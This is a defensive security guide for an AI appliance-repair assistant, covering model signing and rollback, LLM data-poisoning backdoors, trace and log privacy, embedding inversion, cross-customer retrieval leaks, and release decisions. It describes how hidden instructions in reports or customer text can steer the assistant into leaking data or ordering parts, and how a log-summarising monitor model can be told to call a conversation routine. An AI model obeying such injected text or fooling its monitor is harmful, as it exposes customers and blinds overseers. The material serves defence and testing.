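NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Users following the instructions download the model, the signature and the public certificate from NVIDIA's services. An attacker who controlled those services could replace all three, so a careful team would download the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel and keep it for later checks.

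If a publisher doesn't sign its models, the repair company can still sign its own copy. It also has to sign its own copy of a signed model if it merges an adapter into the weights or converts them to a lower-precision number format, because either step changes the hashes and breaks the publisher's signature. The company's signature means that a named person at the company approved these exact files. It carries no assurance from the publisher, so the approval record should include the commit the files came from and every change made since.

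### An old release with a valid signature

A signature remains valid after a team stops trusting the files. Suppose the company approves release 7, then replaces it because its adapter gave dangerous advice about gas valves. If an attacker with access to storage puts release 7 back, verification succeeds because every hash matches and the signer is correct. An employee could accidentally cause the same rollback by restoring a backup.

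To prevent this, the team needs a separate record of the release currently allowed to load, identified by the hash of its manifest. After checking the signature, the loading script compares the package with this record. People who can write to the model store should not be able to edit the record. If the team has to return to an older release in an emergency, an authorised person changes the record and notes who did it and why.

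### What nobody can learn from a signature

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that they haven't changed since, but not that the publisher is honest, that the signer looked at the template, or that the training data was clean. For example, the people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed their script.

Training data is the hardest of these to check. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens.

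At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. Larger models train on more text, so researchers had assumed that an attacker would need proportionally more poisoned documents. For the largest model tested, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This kind of backdoor is a denial-of-service attack. A customer who received gibberish would probably not attempt a dangerous electrical repair because of it. The experiments do not show that 250 documents could teach a model to give fluent, dangerous repair advice for one brand of dryer. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched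 a model's output from English to German.

Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning result is the most relevant to the repair company. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. If the company trains an adapter on technicians' reports, thousands of honest reports may not offset a few hundred malicious ones. It should train only on reports that staff have checked, and store a list of those reports with the adapter.

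### The acceptance test

The team should test these checks in staging, a copy of the live system, before relying on them. A package like the one listed at the start has 11 files, including its chat template, and the adapter and embedding model add more. Each test needs to be run only once, as with other tests of ordinary code.

| Package in staging | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The approved package, unchanged | It loads and answers a test question |
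| One byte changed in one file, repeated for every file | Refused: a hash doesn't match |
| One file missing, or one extra file | Refused: the files don't match the manifest |
| No signature file | Refused: no signature |
| The right files, signed by a test identity | Refused: wrong signer |
| The previous release, with its valid signature | Refused: not the current release |

The tester has to change a byte that leaves the file working, such as a digit in the image-size limit or a letter in the template, so that only verification can stop it from loading. Deleting a bracket from `config.json` would make the file unreadable, and the server would fail to load it even with verification switched off. The log should show that the verification step rejected the package before the server opened the model. The tester should then turn verification off in staging and confirm that the altered package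 loads.

The same tests should cover every way a server can start, including a restart after a crash and the automatic start of extra servers when traffic is high. Teams sometimes add verification to the deployment script and forget that a restarted server reads the files directly. The tester should also crash the verification program and confirm that the server stays down, because a script that continues after an error would let an attacker bypass the check by breaking it.

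Refusing to load the model files takes the assistant offline, so somebody will be tempted to bypass the check. It helps to keep a second copy of the current package on separate storage and to write down who may approve an exception.

### Keeping the approved files in place

OpenSSF recommends checking signatures each time someone uses a model, including when it enters a registry and when a team deploys it. For the repair assistant, this means checking every time the server starts. Hashing 7 GB of weights takes only about 14 seconds at a reading speed of 500 MB a second, and the server has to read the files anyway.

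Someone could still change a file in the seconds between verification and loading, so the files should be kept in read-only storage. The model server's account should be able to read the store but not write to it, and only the deployment process should be able to add a release. This also limits the damage from a flaw in an image decoder, because an attacker who takes over the server can't leave an altered template for the next restart. To test the restriction, someone logs in with the server's account and tries to edit a file.

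The server should also have no route to the registry. Many libraries download a missing file automatically, so a typo in a path can make the server load whatever is online instead of the approved local file. If the server can't reach the registry, the same typo produces an error message.

Before approving a new release, the team should scan all the files, reject pickle files and unexpected scripts, and read every change to the small text files. It should then run a behavioural regression test, which gives the old and new releases the same photos and questions. A script should compare only the error codes read from displays, catalogue part numbers, safety warnings and top-ranked passages, because comparing whole answers would produce hundreds of harmless differences in wording. The test is a good way to catch a lowered image limit, a mismatched embedding model or an adapter that has made the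 model worse at reading small print.

Regression tests are weak against backdoors. If a trigger appears in one customer question in 5,000, a set of 500 typical questions has only about a 10% chance of containing it:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

Even then, the tester would see one wrong part number and might dismiss it as an ordinary mistake. For templates, the team can improve its chance of finding a trigger without running the model. Code can quickly pass 100,000 old questions through both the approved and the new template. At the same trigger rate, about 20 of those questions would activate the trigger. Any unexplained difference between the two prompts a question produces is worth investigating.

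A backdoor in the weights leaves no such text to compare. The company can choose a publisher with a reputation to lose and avoid repackaged copies when the original is available. Beyond that, the company has to rely on the limits it has placed around the model. Those limits stop a backdoored model from placing an order without the customer's confirmation or loading an image from an outside server, but they don't prevent false safety advice, such as that a capacitor is safe to touch.

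## Checking what logs and stored copies reveal

In A9, an insider with log access reads customers' data in the traces, and in A10, one customer receives another's records. The company already holds the data, so neither case requires a hostile photo or a cleverly worded report. The team has to find every copy and check who can read it.

### One photo in eight places

Suppose a customer uploads a photo of a washing machine and types, "E18 again. Can I fix it before I go into hospital on Friday?" A parcel on top of the machine shows the customer's name and address. The table traces the photo and question through the repair company's systems. The details are illustrative, but a real team should be able to fill in every cell.

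| Copy | Content | Who can read it | Kept for | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-server log | Time and internet address; also the question, if the page puts it in the web address | Server administrators | 30 days | Wait for expiry, or edit the file |
| Trace | Question, photo, retrieved passages, tool calls, answer | Developers, support staff | 30 days | By conversation identifier |
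| Error report | Whatever the program was handling when it failed, sometimes the whole request | Developers | 90 days | By hand, unless it carries the identifier |
| Image cache | Decoded photo, or features computed from it | The model server's account | Until the cache fills or the server restarts | Clear the cache |
| Vector index | Question, answer and embeddings, if the company saves solved cases | Retriever, database administrators | No limit | By source identifier, for every passage |
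| Evaluation dataset | Conversations that staff saved because the answer was bad | Developers, outside testers | No limit | By hand, unless each example carries the identifier |
| Backup | Copies of most of the above | Server administrators | One year | Wait for expiry; repeat all deletions after a restore |
| Outside monitoring service | A second copy of the trace | Developers, the service's staff | Depends on the contract | The service's deletion function, then its backups |

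User feedback can affect how long a trace is kept, though few people would think of it as a privacy setting. According to tianpan.co's *The AI Observability Leak* (2026), the hosted tracing service LangSmith keeps ordinary traces for 14 days but those with user feedback for 400, and customers on the hosted plan can't change this. A thumbs-down click on the E18 answer would therefore preserve the parcel label for over a year. The source is a personal blog and such terms change, so a team should check its own contract.

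Tracing software can keep more than one copy of a user's photo even when it runs in-house. ClickHouse's *Langfuse* describes a popular open-source tracing platform that keeps traces in one database, uses another for queues and caching, and puts large items and raw events in file storage. A developer who deletes the trace from the first database should check whether the photo is still in file storage.

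### What a photo adds

Customers rarely check everything in a picture before uploading it. A kitchen photo can include a child's face reflected in the oven door, a prescription on the worktop or an open email on a laptop in the background. The file's metadata may record where and when the customer took the photo. Some files also contain a small preview that still shows what the customer cropped out.

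Redaction software usually searches text for names, phone numbers and postcodes, and replaces them with placeholders. In a trace, the photo is either a link or a long Base64 string, so a text search can't find the postcode on the parcel. Text-recognition software could find a clearly printed label, but it might miss handwriting and would not look for faces. Blurring software can hide many faces but will miss some.

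The company can avoid much of this by storing less of the picture. The page could ask the customer to crop the photo to the display, and the trace could keep only that crop. If the question is just about an error code, the trace may need only the code that the model read. The application should also delete the original upload after re-encoding it, because the original still has its metadata.

### How much of each request to keep

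David C's advice to consider logging the model's full input and output conflicts with this. Microsoft also recommends logging prompts and context, and keeping audit trails that support forensic analysis.

Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports that attackers used stolen Amazon cloud credentials to run language models at several organisations' expense. None of the victims had turned on full logging, which was off by default, so they couldn't tell what the attackers had used the models for. The security company Permiso then deliberately leaked one of its own keys with logging turned on. Over two days, it recorded more than 75,000 successful model requests, almost all for sexual role-play.

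OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has the opposite default. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises monitoring software not to capture instructions, user messages or model outputs unless the developer opts in. Retrieval queries, tool inputs and tool results are also opt-in. Developers who want the content can put it in the trace itself, which OpenTelemetry suggests for settings such as testing before release. For production systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference in the trace, so that the company can control access to each separately. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, reported in August 2026 that content capture was still opt-in and noted that OpenTelemetry leaves retention, access and redaction to the operator.

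A team that keeps only 1% of its traces could still be storing every customer's photo without realising it. Under the conventions, the function that uploads content to separate storage should run whether or not the software keeps the trace, and the switches that keep content out of traces should not affect the upload.

| Method | What an investigator loses | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Full capture | Nothing, until the traces expire | Everything, to anyone who can open a trace |
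| Redaction | Names and addresses, and perhaps the web address that carried stolen data out | Most of what the photos show |
| Sampling 1% of requests | The other 99% | The sampled requests, in full |
| References to encrypted content | Quick searches across all conversations; all content if the keys are lost | Content, to anyone with access to the keys |
| Deletion after 14 days | Evidence of any attack that comes to light later | The last 14 days, in full |

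Random sampling is a particularly poor way to investigate rare attacks. If a hostile repair report reaches 20 customers and the company keeps 1% of traces, the chance that it has even one of those conversations is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

Keeping every trace with a failed tool call would catch some early attempts, but an order that leaks through an image link may cause no error.

The repair company could keep for a year a small record of every request, without the photo or text. It would contain the time, the model release, the identifiers and scores of the retrieved entries, the tools called, and whether each call succeeded. OpenTelemetry's minimum for a retrieved document is an identifier and a score, so this fits the standard. If staff discovered a hostile report, they could list every conversation that had received it without opening any of them.

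The full content would go into encrypted storage for 30 days, and two named people could open it or keep it longer for an incident. Each conversation would have its own encryption key. Deleting that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups, provided nobody has backed up the key too. After 30 days, an investigator could still find out who received the hostile report but not what the assistant told them. That loss seems acceptable because the company could still warn those customers.

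The small record also needs protection because it has to identify the customer. Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed* (2026) describes a breach at MyLovely.AI in which nearly 70,000 of the exposed prompts could be linked to user IDs. The repair company should use a random identifier in the record and keep the list that matches identifiers to customers in a separate database.

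### Logs that anyone could open

In January 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz found that a database run by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek was open to the internet with no login. It held over a million log entries, dated from 6 January 2025, including chat history and API keys in plain text. One column held the names of spans, which are the individual steps in a trace, so this was the kind of store A9 covers. Visitors had full control of the database, so they could also change the data.

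Wiz researchers found DeepSeek's exposed database within minutes by looking at about 30 of the company's public web addresses and then checking for services on unusual ports. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. One request can produce many log entries, so the count of a million entries is a poor guide to how many people the exposure affected.

Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes a 2026 exposure at 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The service had left a cloud storage area open to the public. The storage area held 22.72 terabytes of data, including nearly 9 terabytes of images and over 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses. More than 26,000 archives contained conversations and the files people had attached to them.

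Much of the image data was probably AI-generated, so the total overstates the number of private photos. Cybernews thinks the exposure was very likely accidental and found no evidence that criminals had copied the data. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* says the researchers found the storage in early August and it was closed a month later, but nobody outside the company knows how long it had been open. The files included support-chatbot logs from a sex-doll manufacturer. People who wrote to that chatbot may never have heard of 302.ai, just as the repair company's customers won't know the name of its monitoring service.

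Safety software can leak data into logs as well. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different models, lets operators add their own checks, called guardrails. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that if a guardrail returned the whole request, the log could include the header with the sender's API key. Anyone with access to the operator's telemetry could read the key. A redactor that removes a fixed list of fields will miss a field that nobody expected. The repair company should instead list the fields that may enter a trace and drop all others.

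### Recovering text from embeddings

A team may assume that a vector index is safe to share because it contains only numbers. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested this with vec2text, a method that Morris and colleagues published in 2023. The attacker has a stolen vector e and can use the embedding model φ that produced it. One trained model makes a first guess at the text, and another, the corrector C, improves each guess xₜ:

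xₜ₊₁ = C(xₜ, φ(xₜ), e, e − φ(xₜ))

At each step, the attacker embeds the latest guess and gives the corrector the guess, its vector, the stolen vector and the difference between the two vectors. The process stops when the guess no longer gets closer to the stolen vector. In this study, it ran for at most five steps.

The researchers trained the attack on public web passages and tested it on 800 texts per category, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share of texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

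| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health-related texts were questions to a chatbot and often used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to recover. The study doesn't show how well the attack would work on medical notes or a full page of a repair manual, and it didn't measure how often names and numbers were recovered correctly. Morris and colleagues had recovered 92% of 32-token texts in their best setting, but they used different data and more favourable conditions, so this study's lower figures don't mean that newer embedding models are safer.

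A customer's question to the repair assistant is often about as long as the test texts. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five professional graphics cards, which a determined insider could rent. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, which needs no training and no leaked pairs of texts and vectors, only the ability to send text to the embedding model. If the repair company uses an open-weight embedding model, anyone can download it and send it text.

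Some defences change the stored vectors. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains why multiplying every vector by a secret number doesn't work. If the secret number is 3, the vector (4, 3) becomes (12, 9). An attacker can divide either vector by its length and get (0.8, 0.6) without knowing the secret number. Adding random noise can make recovery harder, but enough noise will also change which entries rank first. The company should therefore give the index the same access rules and deletion dates as the text it came from.

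### Another customer's records

The repair assistant's index initially contains only manuals and technicians' reports. Suppose the company adds past conversations so that a customer can ask about "the same fault as last time". Two neighbours own the same model of dryer, and one asks why it has stopped again. The other neighbour's conversation scores 0.93 against the new question and the customer's own scores 0.88, so the neighbour's ranks first.

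The database should apply a permission filter during the search, so that only shared entries and the customer's own can reach the top k. Code can also remove forbidden entries after the search, as long as it does so before assembling the prompt. But if strangers' conversations fill all k places, filtering afterwards leaves the customer with no results, even if a good match ranked next.

Filtering the model's answer comes too late. The model could phrase the neighbour's address in a way the filter doesn't recognise, or a hidden instruction in a report could make the model send the address elsewhere. Even if the filter catches the address, the trace already contains a copy of the neighbour's conversation.

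Missing permission rules are common in ordinary databases. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that Crissy Field, a German security firm, scanned applications made with an AI coding tool. Of the 34,545 that used the Supabase database service, 24,664 (71%) returned records without a login. Some of those records were probably meant to be public, but 7,403 sites exposed email addresses. The researchers blamed missing row-level security, a database rule that sets which rows each user can read. Such a rule still applies when a developer adds a new search route and forgets to include a permission filter.

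To test A10, the team creates two invented customers with the same fault and puts a different marker in each one's conversation and photo. The tester logs in as one customer, asks about the fault, and looks for the other's markers in both the assembled prompt and the answer. A marker in the prompt shows that a filter is missing, even if the answer omits it. The other customer's marker should appear when the filter is switched off in the test copy. The tester should also repeat the questions immediately after switching accounts, because a store of saved answers could return the previous customer's reply without running a search.

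### Hostile text in the log

An attacker can also use text in a trace to target the staff who read it. In cross-site scripting, a web page runs an attacker's text as code. If a log viewer has this flaw, a filename or the camera name in a photo's metadata could run a script in an employee's browser, using that employee's login. The script might then open every trace the employee can see, giving an anonymous customer an insider's access without a stolen password.

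As David C notes, cross-site scripting has a reliable fix. The viewer converts special characters so that the browser displays them instead of running them. It must do this for every field, including metadata that developers seldom look at. To test this, the tester inserts into each field a harmless script that would change the page title if it ran. The tester then opens the trace in every viewer the staff use and checks that the title stays the same.

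Escaping characters doesn't protect an AI that summarises logs. Suppose a model reads the day's traces and reports suspicious ones to the developers. A customer can write a sentence telling the model to describe the conversation as routine. If the model has hundreds of traces in its input and can send messages, an injected instruction could also expose far more data than the repair assistant handles in one conversation.

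The company should give the summarising model one trace at a time and no tools, and accept only a category from a fixed list as its output. Ordinary code should count failed tool calls and requests to unknown web addresses, because instructions in a customer's text can't make it skip any. To check this, the tester plants a trace that contains both a failed tool call and an instruction to ignore it, and confirms that the alert still arrives.

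### Planting markers and asking for deletion

The main test for A9 uses canaries, like the test for A5, but gives each part of the request a different one so that a match shows which part leaked:

1. Put one marker in the question, one on a printed label in the photo and one in the photo's metadata.
2. Send the request through the web page. Then cause an error, click the thumbs-down button and save the conversation to the evaluation dataset, so that the less obvious copies exist.
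3. Search every store in the table, including the outside service.
4. Log in with each role, such as another customer, a technician, a support worker and a developer, and record which markers each can see.
5. Request deletion in the way a customer would.
6. Wait for the promised period, then repeat the searches. Restore a backup in the test copy and search again.

A text search won't find the marker on the label, so the tester has to decode any Base64 strings, run text-recognition software on the stored images and check a few by eye. A cache of computed features contains no readable marker, so the tester should look for the photo's cache key instead. Searching the vector index with the original question should return the saved conversation near the top of the results before deletion and not at all afterwards.

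The tester should confirm that each search finds its marker at least once before deletion, or know why that store never received the marker. Otherwise, an empty result after deletion might only mean that the search doesn't work.

Searching can't show what an outside company does with its copy. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that researchers at the security company Dragos investigated this by sending AI providers nearly two million prompts between July and November 2026. The prompts contained unique links and fake credentials, so the researchers could detect when someone used them. They found evidence of break-ins affecting at least three hosting providers, and some resellers could keep prompts through ordinary logging. Data also leaked from requests marked for zero retention.

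UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that researchers put each secret in only one request to one provider. They also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers, which let them work out where the leaks occurred. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that OpenRouter, which directs requests to different providers, has since adopted this kind of test itself.

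The repair company hosts its own model, but it can try the same method on its monitoring service. It could put a fake password and a unique link to its own server into a test trace, then watch for use of either. In the Dragos study, someone opened some links months after a single request, so a week of watching is too short. Even if nobody uses the link or password, the service may have leaked the trace, because a person can read a password without trying it.

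If a marker survives deletion in a store inside the company, someone should take responsibility for that store and add the missing deletion step. Until the test passes when repeated, the privacy notice should tell customers the longest time any copy remains.

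## Choosing standard controls and deciding on release

Once the team has tested all ten abuse cases, someone has to decide whether customers may use the assistant. Managers often ask whether the assistant "meets the standard", by which they could mean a law, a standard from a recognised standards body, official guidance or common industry practice. A company has to obey any law that applies to it, but it can usually choose whether to follow the others unless a contract requires them.

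### What each kind of standard asks for

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

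Home-repair advice is not among those examples, so Article 15 probably won't apply to the repair assistant. A lawyer should check again if an appliance maker wants to build the assistant into its machines. Data-protection law applies either way, as long as the company handles customers' photos and addresses.

Article 15, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also lists attacks that providers should guard against "where appropriate", including data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't name prompt injection, though an injection could count as an input designed to make the model err. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, quotes a duty to resist "unauthorised third parties". The technician in A6 has permission to submit reports, so lawyers could argue about whether that duty covers a false report.

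The most relevant formal standard is EN 304 223, a European Standard from the standards body ETSI. In December 2025 it replaced TS 104 223, a technical specification ETSI had published that April. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national standards bodies to adopt the new version. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations, so a company shouldn't assume that following the standard satisfies Article 15.

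The repair company both adapts a model and runs it, so in ETSI's terms it is a "developer" and a "system operator". If it claims to follow the standard, it has to meet the requirements for both roles. One requirement is to manage the risk from functions the system doesn't need, such as the video input that the company's model accepts but no customer uses.

In the United States, NIST is turning SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, into shorter selections, called overlays, for particular kinds of AI system. It renamed the project in October 2026, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The repair assistant would come under the planned overlay for language-model assistants or,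 because it can order parts, the one for single agents. NIST had listed no draft of either as of the October update. It says the overlays will be voluntary.

OWASP's list is a fair guide to common practice. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 edition recommends giving models fewer tools, with fewer functions and permissions, and limiting how many requests one source can make. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that OWASP no longer considers it enough to limit the number of requests, because some requests use far more resources than others. In the repair assistant, a large photo uses far more tokens than a typed question.

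| Source | Force | What it asks for | What the company must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Law, for high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; accuracy figures in the instructions for use | What level is "appropriate" |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary formal standard | Necessary permissions only; security tests; logs; incident and recovery plans | Which attacks to test, and the pass marks |
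| NIST overlays | Voluntary guidance, unfinished | Nothing specific yet for a language-model assistant | Which general controls to use |
| OWASP 2026 | Common practice | Limited tools and permissions; quotas; answers based on authoritative sources | How well each measure has to work |

ETSI and OWASP agree on the main points, as both want the company to limit what the system can do and both expect some risk to remain. OWASP recommends designing the application as if an attacker will eventually get the model to follow their instructions. ETSI states that AI systems will carry higher risk even after a company applies controls. David C takes the same view and bases his recommendations on ETSI's earlier specification.

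Some of ETSI's requirements are easy to check. An assessor can ask to see the recovery plan and the record of its last test, or confirm that the team re-ran its evaluations on the model it downloaded. The requirement that a system "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is much harder to assess because it sets no attack budget or success rate. A company could claim to meet it after trying a single old attack template or after hundreds of adaptive attacks. The standard itself contains no numerical pass marks, though ETSI has a companion document on conformance assessment, TS 104 216.

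Article 15 has a similar gap. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in its wording and want their analysis to help develop standards, benchmarks and ways of measuring compliance. The repair company has to set its own pass marks until those exist.

### The main control for each abuse case

The owners in this table are roles, which the company should replace with names.

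| Case | Main control | Type | Evidence that it works | Remaining risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Malformed image | Isolated decoder | Deterministic | Decoder can't reach the network or any credentials | Unknown flaw exposes a photo being decoded | Server engineer |
| A2 Oversized image | Pixel, memory and usage limits | Deterministic | Oversized file fails while another customer's request succeeds | Many accounts send permitted files at once | Server engineer |
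| A3 Order triggered by photo | Order confirmation page | Deterministic, then human | No order goes through without confirmation | Customer approves the wrong part | Ordering developer |
| A4 Perturbed photo or false label | Customer checks the appliance and error code | Probabilistic | Hostile photos cause no more dangerous answers than their harmless twins | Photo misleads the model about something else | Repair-safety manager |
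| A5 Order data sent outside | Outside images blocked; orders kept apart from reports | Deterministic | No hostile answer reaches the test server | Customer clicks a link | Web-page developer |
| A6 False advice | Staff manuals only for safety advice; staff review | Mixed | Planted reports change few answers | Reviewer believes a false report | Knowledge-base editor |
| A7 False photo evidence | Staff compare photos with the manual | Probabilistic | Reviewers find planted edits | Manual doesn't show the altered part | Knowledge-base editor |
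| A8 Replaced model file | Signed manifest and current-release record | Deterministic | Every altered package fails to load | Original model was already compromised | Deployment engineer |
| A9 Readable traces | Encrypted content, restricted access and deletion | Deterministic | Only permitted roles find the markers, and none remain after deletion | Authorised reader misuses access | Privacy manager |
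| A10 Another customer's records | Permission filter during search; separate cache keys | Deterministic | Markers never cross between two test accounts | New search route lacks the filter | Database developer |

The system prompt isn't the main control in any row. SC Media reports that OWASP advises against relying on hidden instructions alone to decide who may do what.

A4, A6 and A7 had the highest impact score in the register because they can injure someone, yet they depend most on human or model judgement. Another deterministic control on the ordering tool won't help with them. The company should leave out the most dangerous appliances and spend most of its remaining test budget on repair advice.

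### When a 2% success rate is tolerable

Suppose a hostile report reaches 1,000 customers before staff notice it, and the model follows the hidden instruction 2% of the time:

1,000 × 0.02 = 20 customers

If the instruction adds an advertisement for a parts shop to the answer, 20 people will read an odd sentence. Staff can remove the report and send a correction, so the company could reasonably tolerate this outcome.

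Now suppose the assistant can order parts without asking, and the instruction makes it buy a £90 part that the supplier won't take back. The same 20 successes cost customers £1,800. With 1,000 customers exposed, at least one unwanted order is almost certain, and the parts may have shipped before anyone complains. Microsoft recommends using validation, policy checks or human approval to constrain irreversible or high-impact actions.

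A confirmation page could prevent some unwanted purchases, but the team has to find out whether customers read it. ETSI requires companies that rely on human oversight to verify the technical measures that support it. The team could show 50 people a page with the wrong part on it. If 10 approve the order, about 4 of the 20 unwanted requests would become purchases. Holding each order for a day before dispatch would let customers cancel some of those.

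Read-only software can't change anything itself, but a customer can still act on its answer. Instructions for bypassing a door lock could cause a permanent injury without any tool call, so a 2% attack success rate would be intolerable there too.

### Three release decisions

The company should set its limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to adjust them to fit. The figures below are invented. Each build is a complete version of the assistant, and each of the first four rows covers 1,000 varied attack trials.

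| Result | Limit | Build 1 | Build 2 | Build 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted but harmless text in the answer | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Order placed without confirmation | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Customer data sent to the wrong person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Altered model packages that loaded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, out of 200 | At least 170 | 178 | 176 | 181 |
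| Decision | | Release | Release with part-ordering disabled | Do not release |

Build 1 meets every limit. Its 20 harmless successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.9%, just inside the company's 3% limit. The tests produced no dangerous advice, but 1,000 clean trials are still compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, or 3 in every 1,000 exposed customers. The live risk should be lower, because the testers put the hostile reports straight into the index, whereas a real attacker would also have to get past staff review. The release record should include the 0.3% figure and this reasoning, because "no dangerous advice" alone would overstate the result.

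In Build 2, a "reorder" button skips the confirmation page. In 20 trials, the model issued an order for an unwanted part, and the code bought it every time. The rest of the assistant is good enough to release, so the company releases it with ordering turned off until the developer has fixed the button. Customers can still get advice and buy parts through the ordinary catalogue. To turn ordering off, the team should remove the ordering credential from the server, because telling the model that it can no longer order would leave the fault in place. The team should then send a hand-written order request and check that it fails.

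Build 3 completes more ordinary tasks than the other builds, but 14 attacks produced advice that could injure someone. There is no tool to disable, because the harm comes from the advice itself. The company could offer a narrower service without a language model, such as a form where the customer types an error code and ordinary software displays the matching page of the staff manual. Build 3 is a clear example of the unsuitable uses that David C warns about.

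### Who may accept the remaining risk

ETSI expects system operators to choose controls in line with their "corporate risk tolerance", but it doesn't say which manager decides. The decision should go to someone who can stop the service and answers for the harm. In the repair company, the head of sales could accept the cost of refunding mistaken orders, but the managing director should decide whether to accept a risk of injury. The developer who built a control shouldn't decide whether its failures are acceptable, even in a small company where that would be convenient.

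David C says that risk owners need to know that no product can remove prompt injection completely, and he warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" it. A company that buys a filter still has to decide what to do about the attacks the filter misses.

The company also can't accept some risks on other people's behalf. It can decide to lose £1,800 of its own money, but a customer who might be injured hasn't agreed to that risk. ETSI requires operators to tell users about threats that developers can't resolve, and to explain the system's limitations and how it could fail. That information helps customers decide whether to follow the system's advice, but it doesn't make dangerous advice acceptable.

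A written acceptance should name the abuse case, the measured rate and its upper limit, who could be harmed, and who made the decision. It should also have an expiry date, because otherwise the company may still be relying on it after replacing the model that the team tested.

### Changes that reopen the threat model

ETSI requires companies to address the security risks of every new or changed setting, so changing a setting can matter even if nobody edits the model.

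| Change | What to update first | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, adapter, template or embedding model | Approved-release record | Package checks (A8); photo attacks (A3, A4); hidden instructions and false entries (A5–A7) |
| New resizing library or image setting | List of every step that shrinks a picture | File tests (A1, A2); photo attacks and small print (A3, A4); stored photos (A7); cache collisions (A10) |
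| New document source | Record of who can write to it | Hidden instructions and false entries (A5–A7); separation of customers, if it contains their records (A10) |
| New tool, or wider permissions for an existing one | List of things the assistant must never do | Hand-written tool requests; unwanted orders and data leaks (A3, A5) |
| New log destination | Table of stored copies | Access and deletion (A9); hostile scripts and outside images on staff screens |

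Tests of deterministic controls are quick, so the team can run them automatically on every build and reserve the long series of attack trials for the changes in the table. ETSI also requires operators to tell users before updating a model, and recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs its own security tests.

Some tests need repeating even when nothing in the application has changed. When a new security advisory for an image library comes out, the team should check the installed version and rerun the file tests. Attack methods also improve, so the team should repeat the adaptive attacks on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months. ETSI recommends regular reviews but sets no interval.

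### When an attack succeeds

ETSI requires companies to create, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan. Suppose a customer sends the repair company a screenshot of an answer with a broken picture in it, and the picture's address contains her postcode. The sequence would be:

1. Disable the tools. The person on duty turns off order lookup and part-ordering in code. If answers can still leak data, that person takes the assistant offline.
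2. Preserve the traces. Staff suspend the 30-day deletion for the conversations involved and copy the logs and caches before restarting any server. They also record the model release and its hashes.
3. Isolate the source. Staff find the report that the conversations have in common, remove it from retrieval and keep a copy outside the index. They suspend the technician's account, although the technician may be a victim whose password someone stole.
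4. Restore verified files and a clean index. Staff check the model package against the current-release record and rebuild the index from a copy made before the hostile report arrived. Last night's backup may contain the report. They also replace any credentials the attacker could have read.
5. Notify people. The company tells the customers whose details leaked, and the data-protection regulator where the law requires it. EU law normally allows 72 hours, so the company may have to report before it understands the cause.
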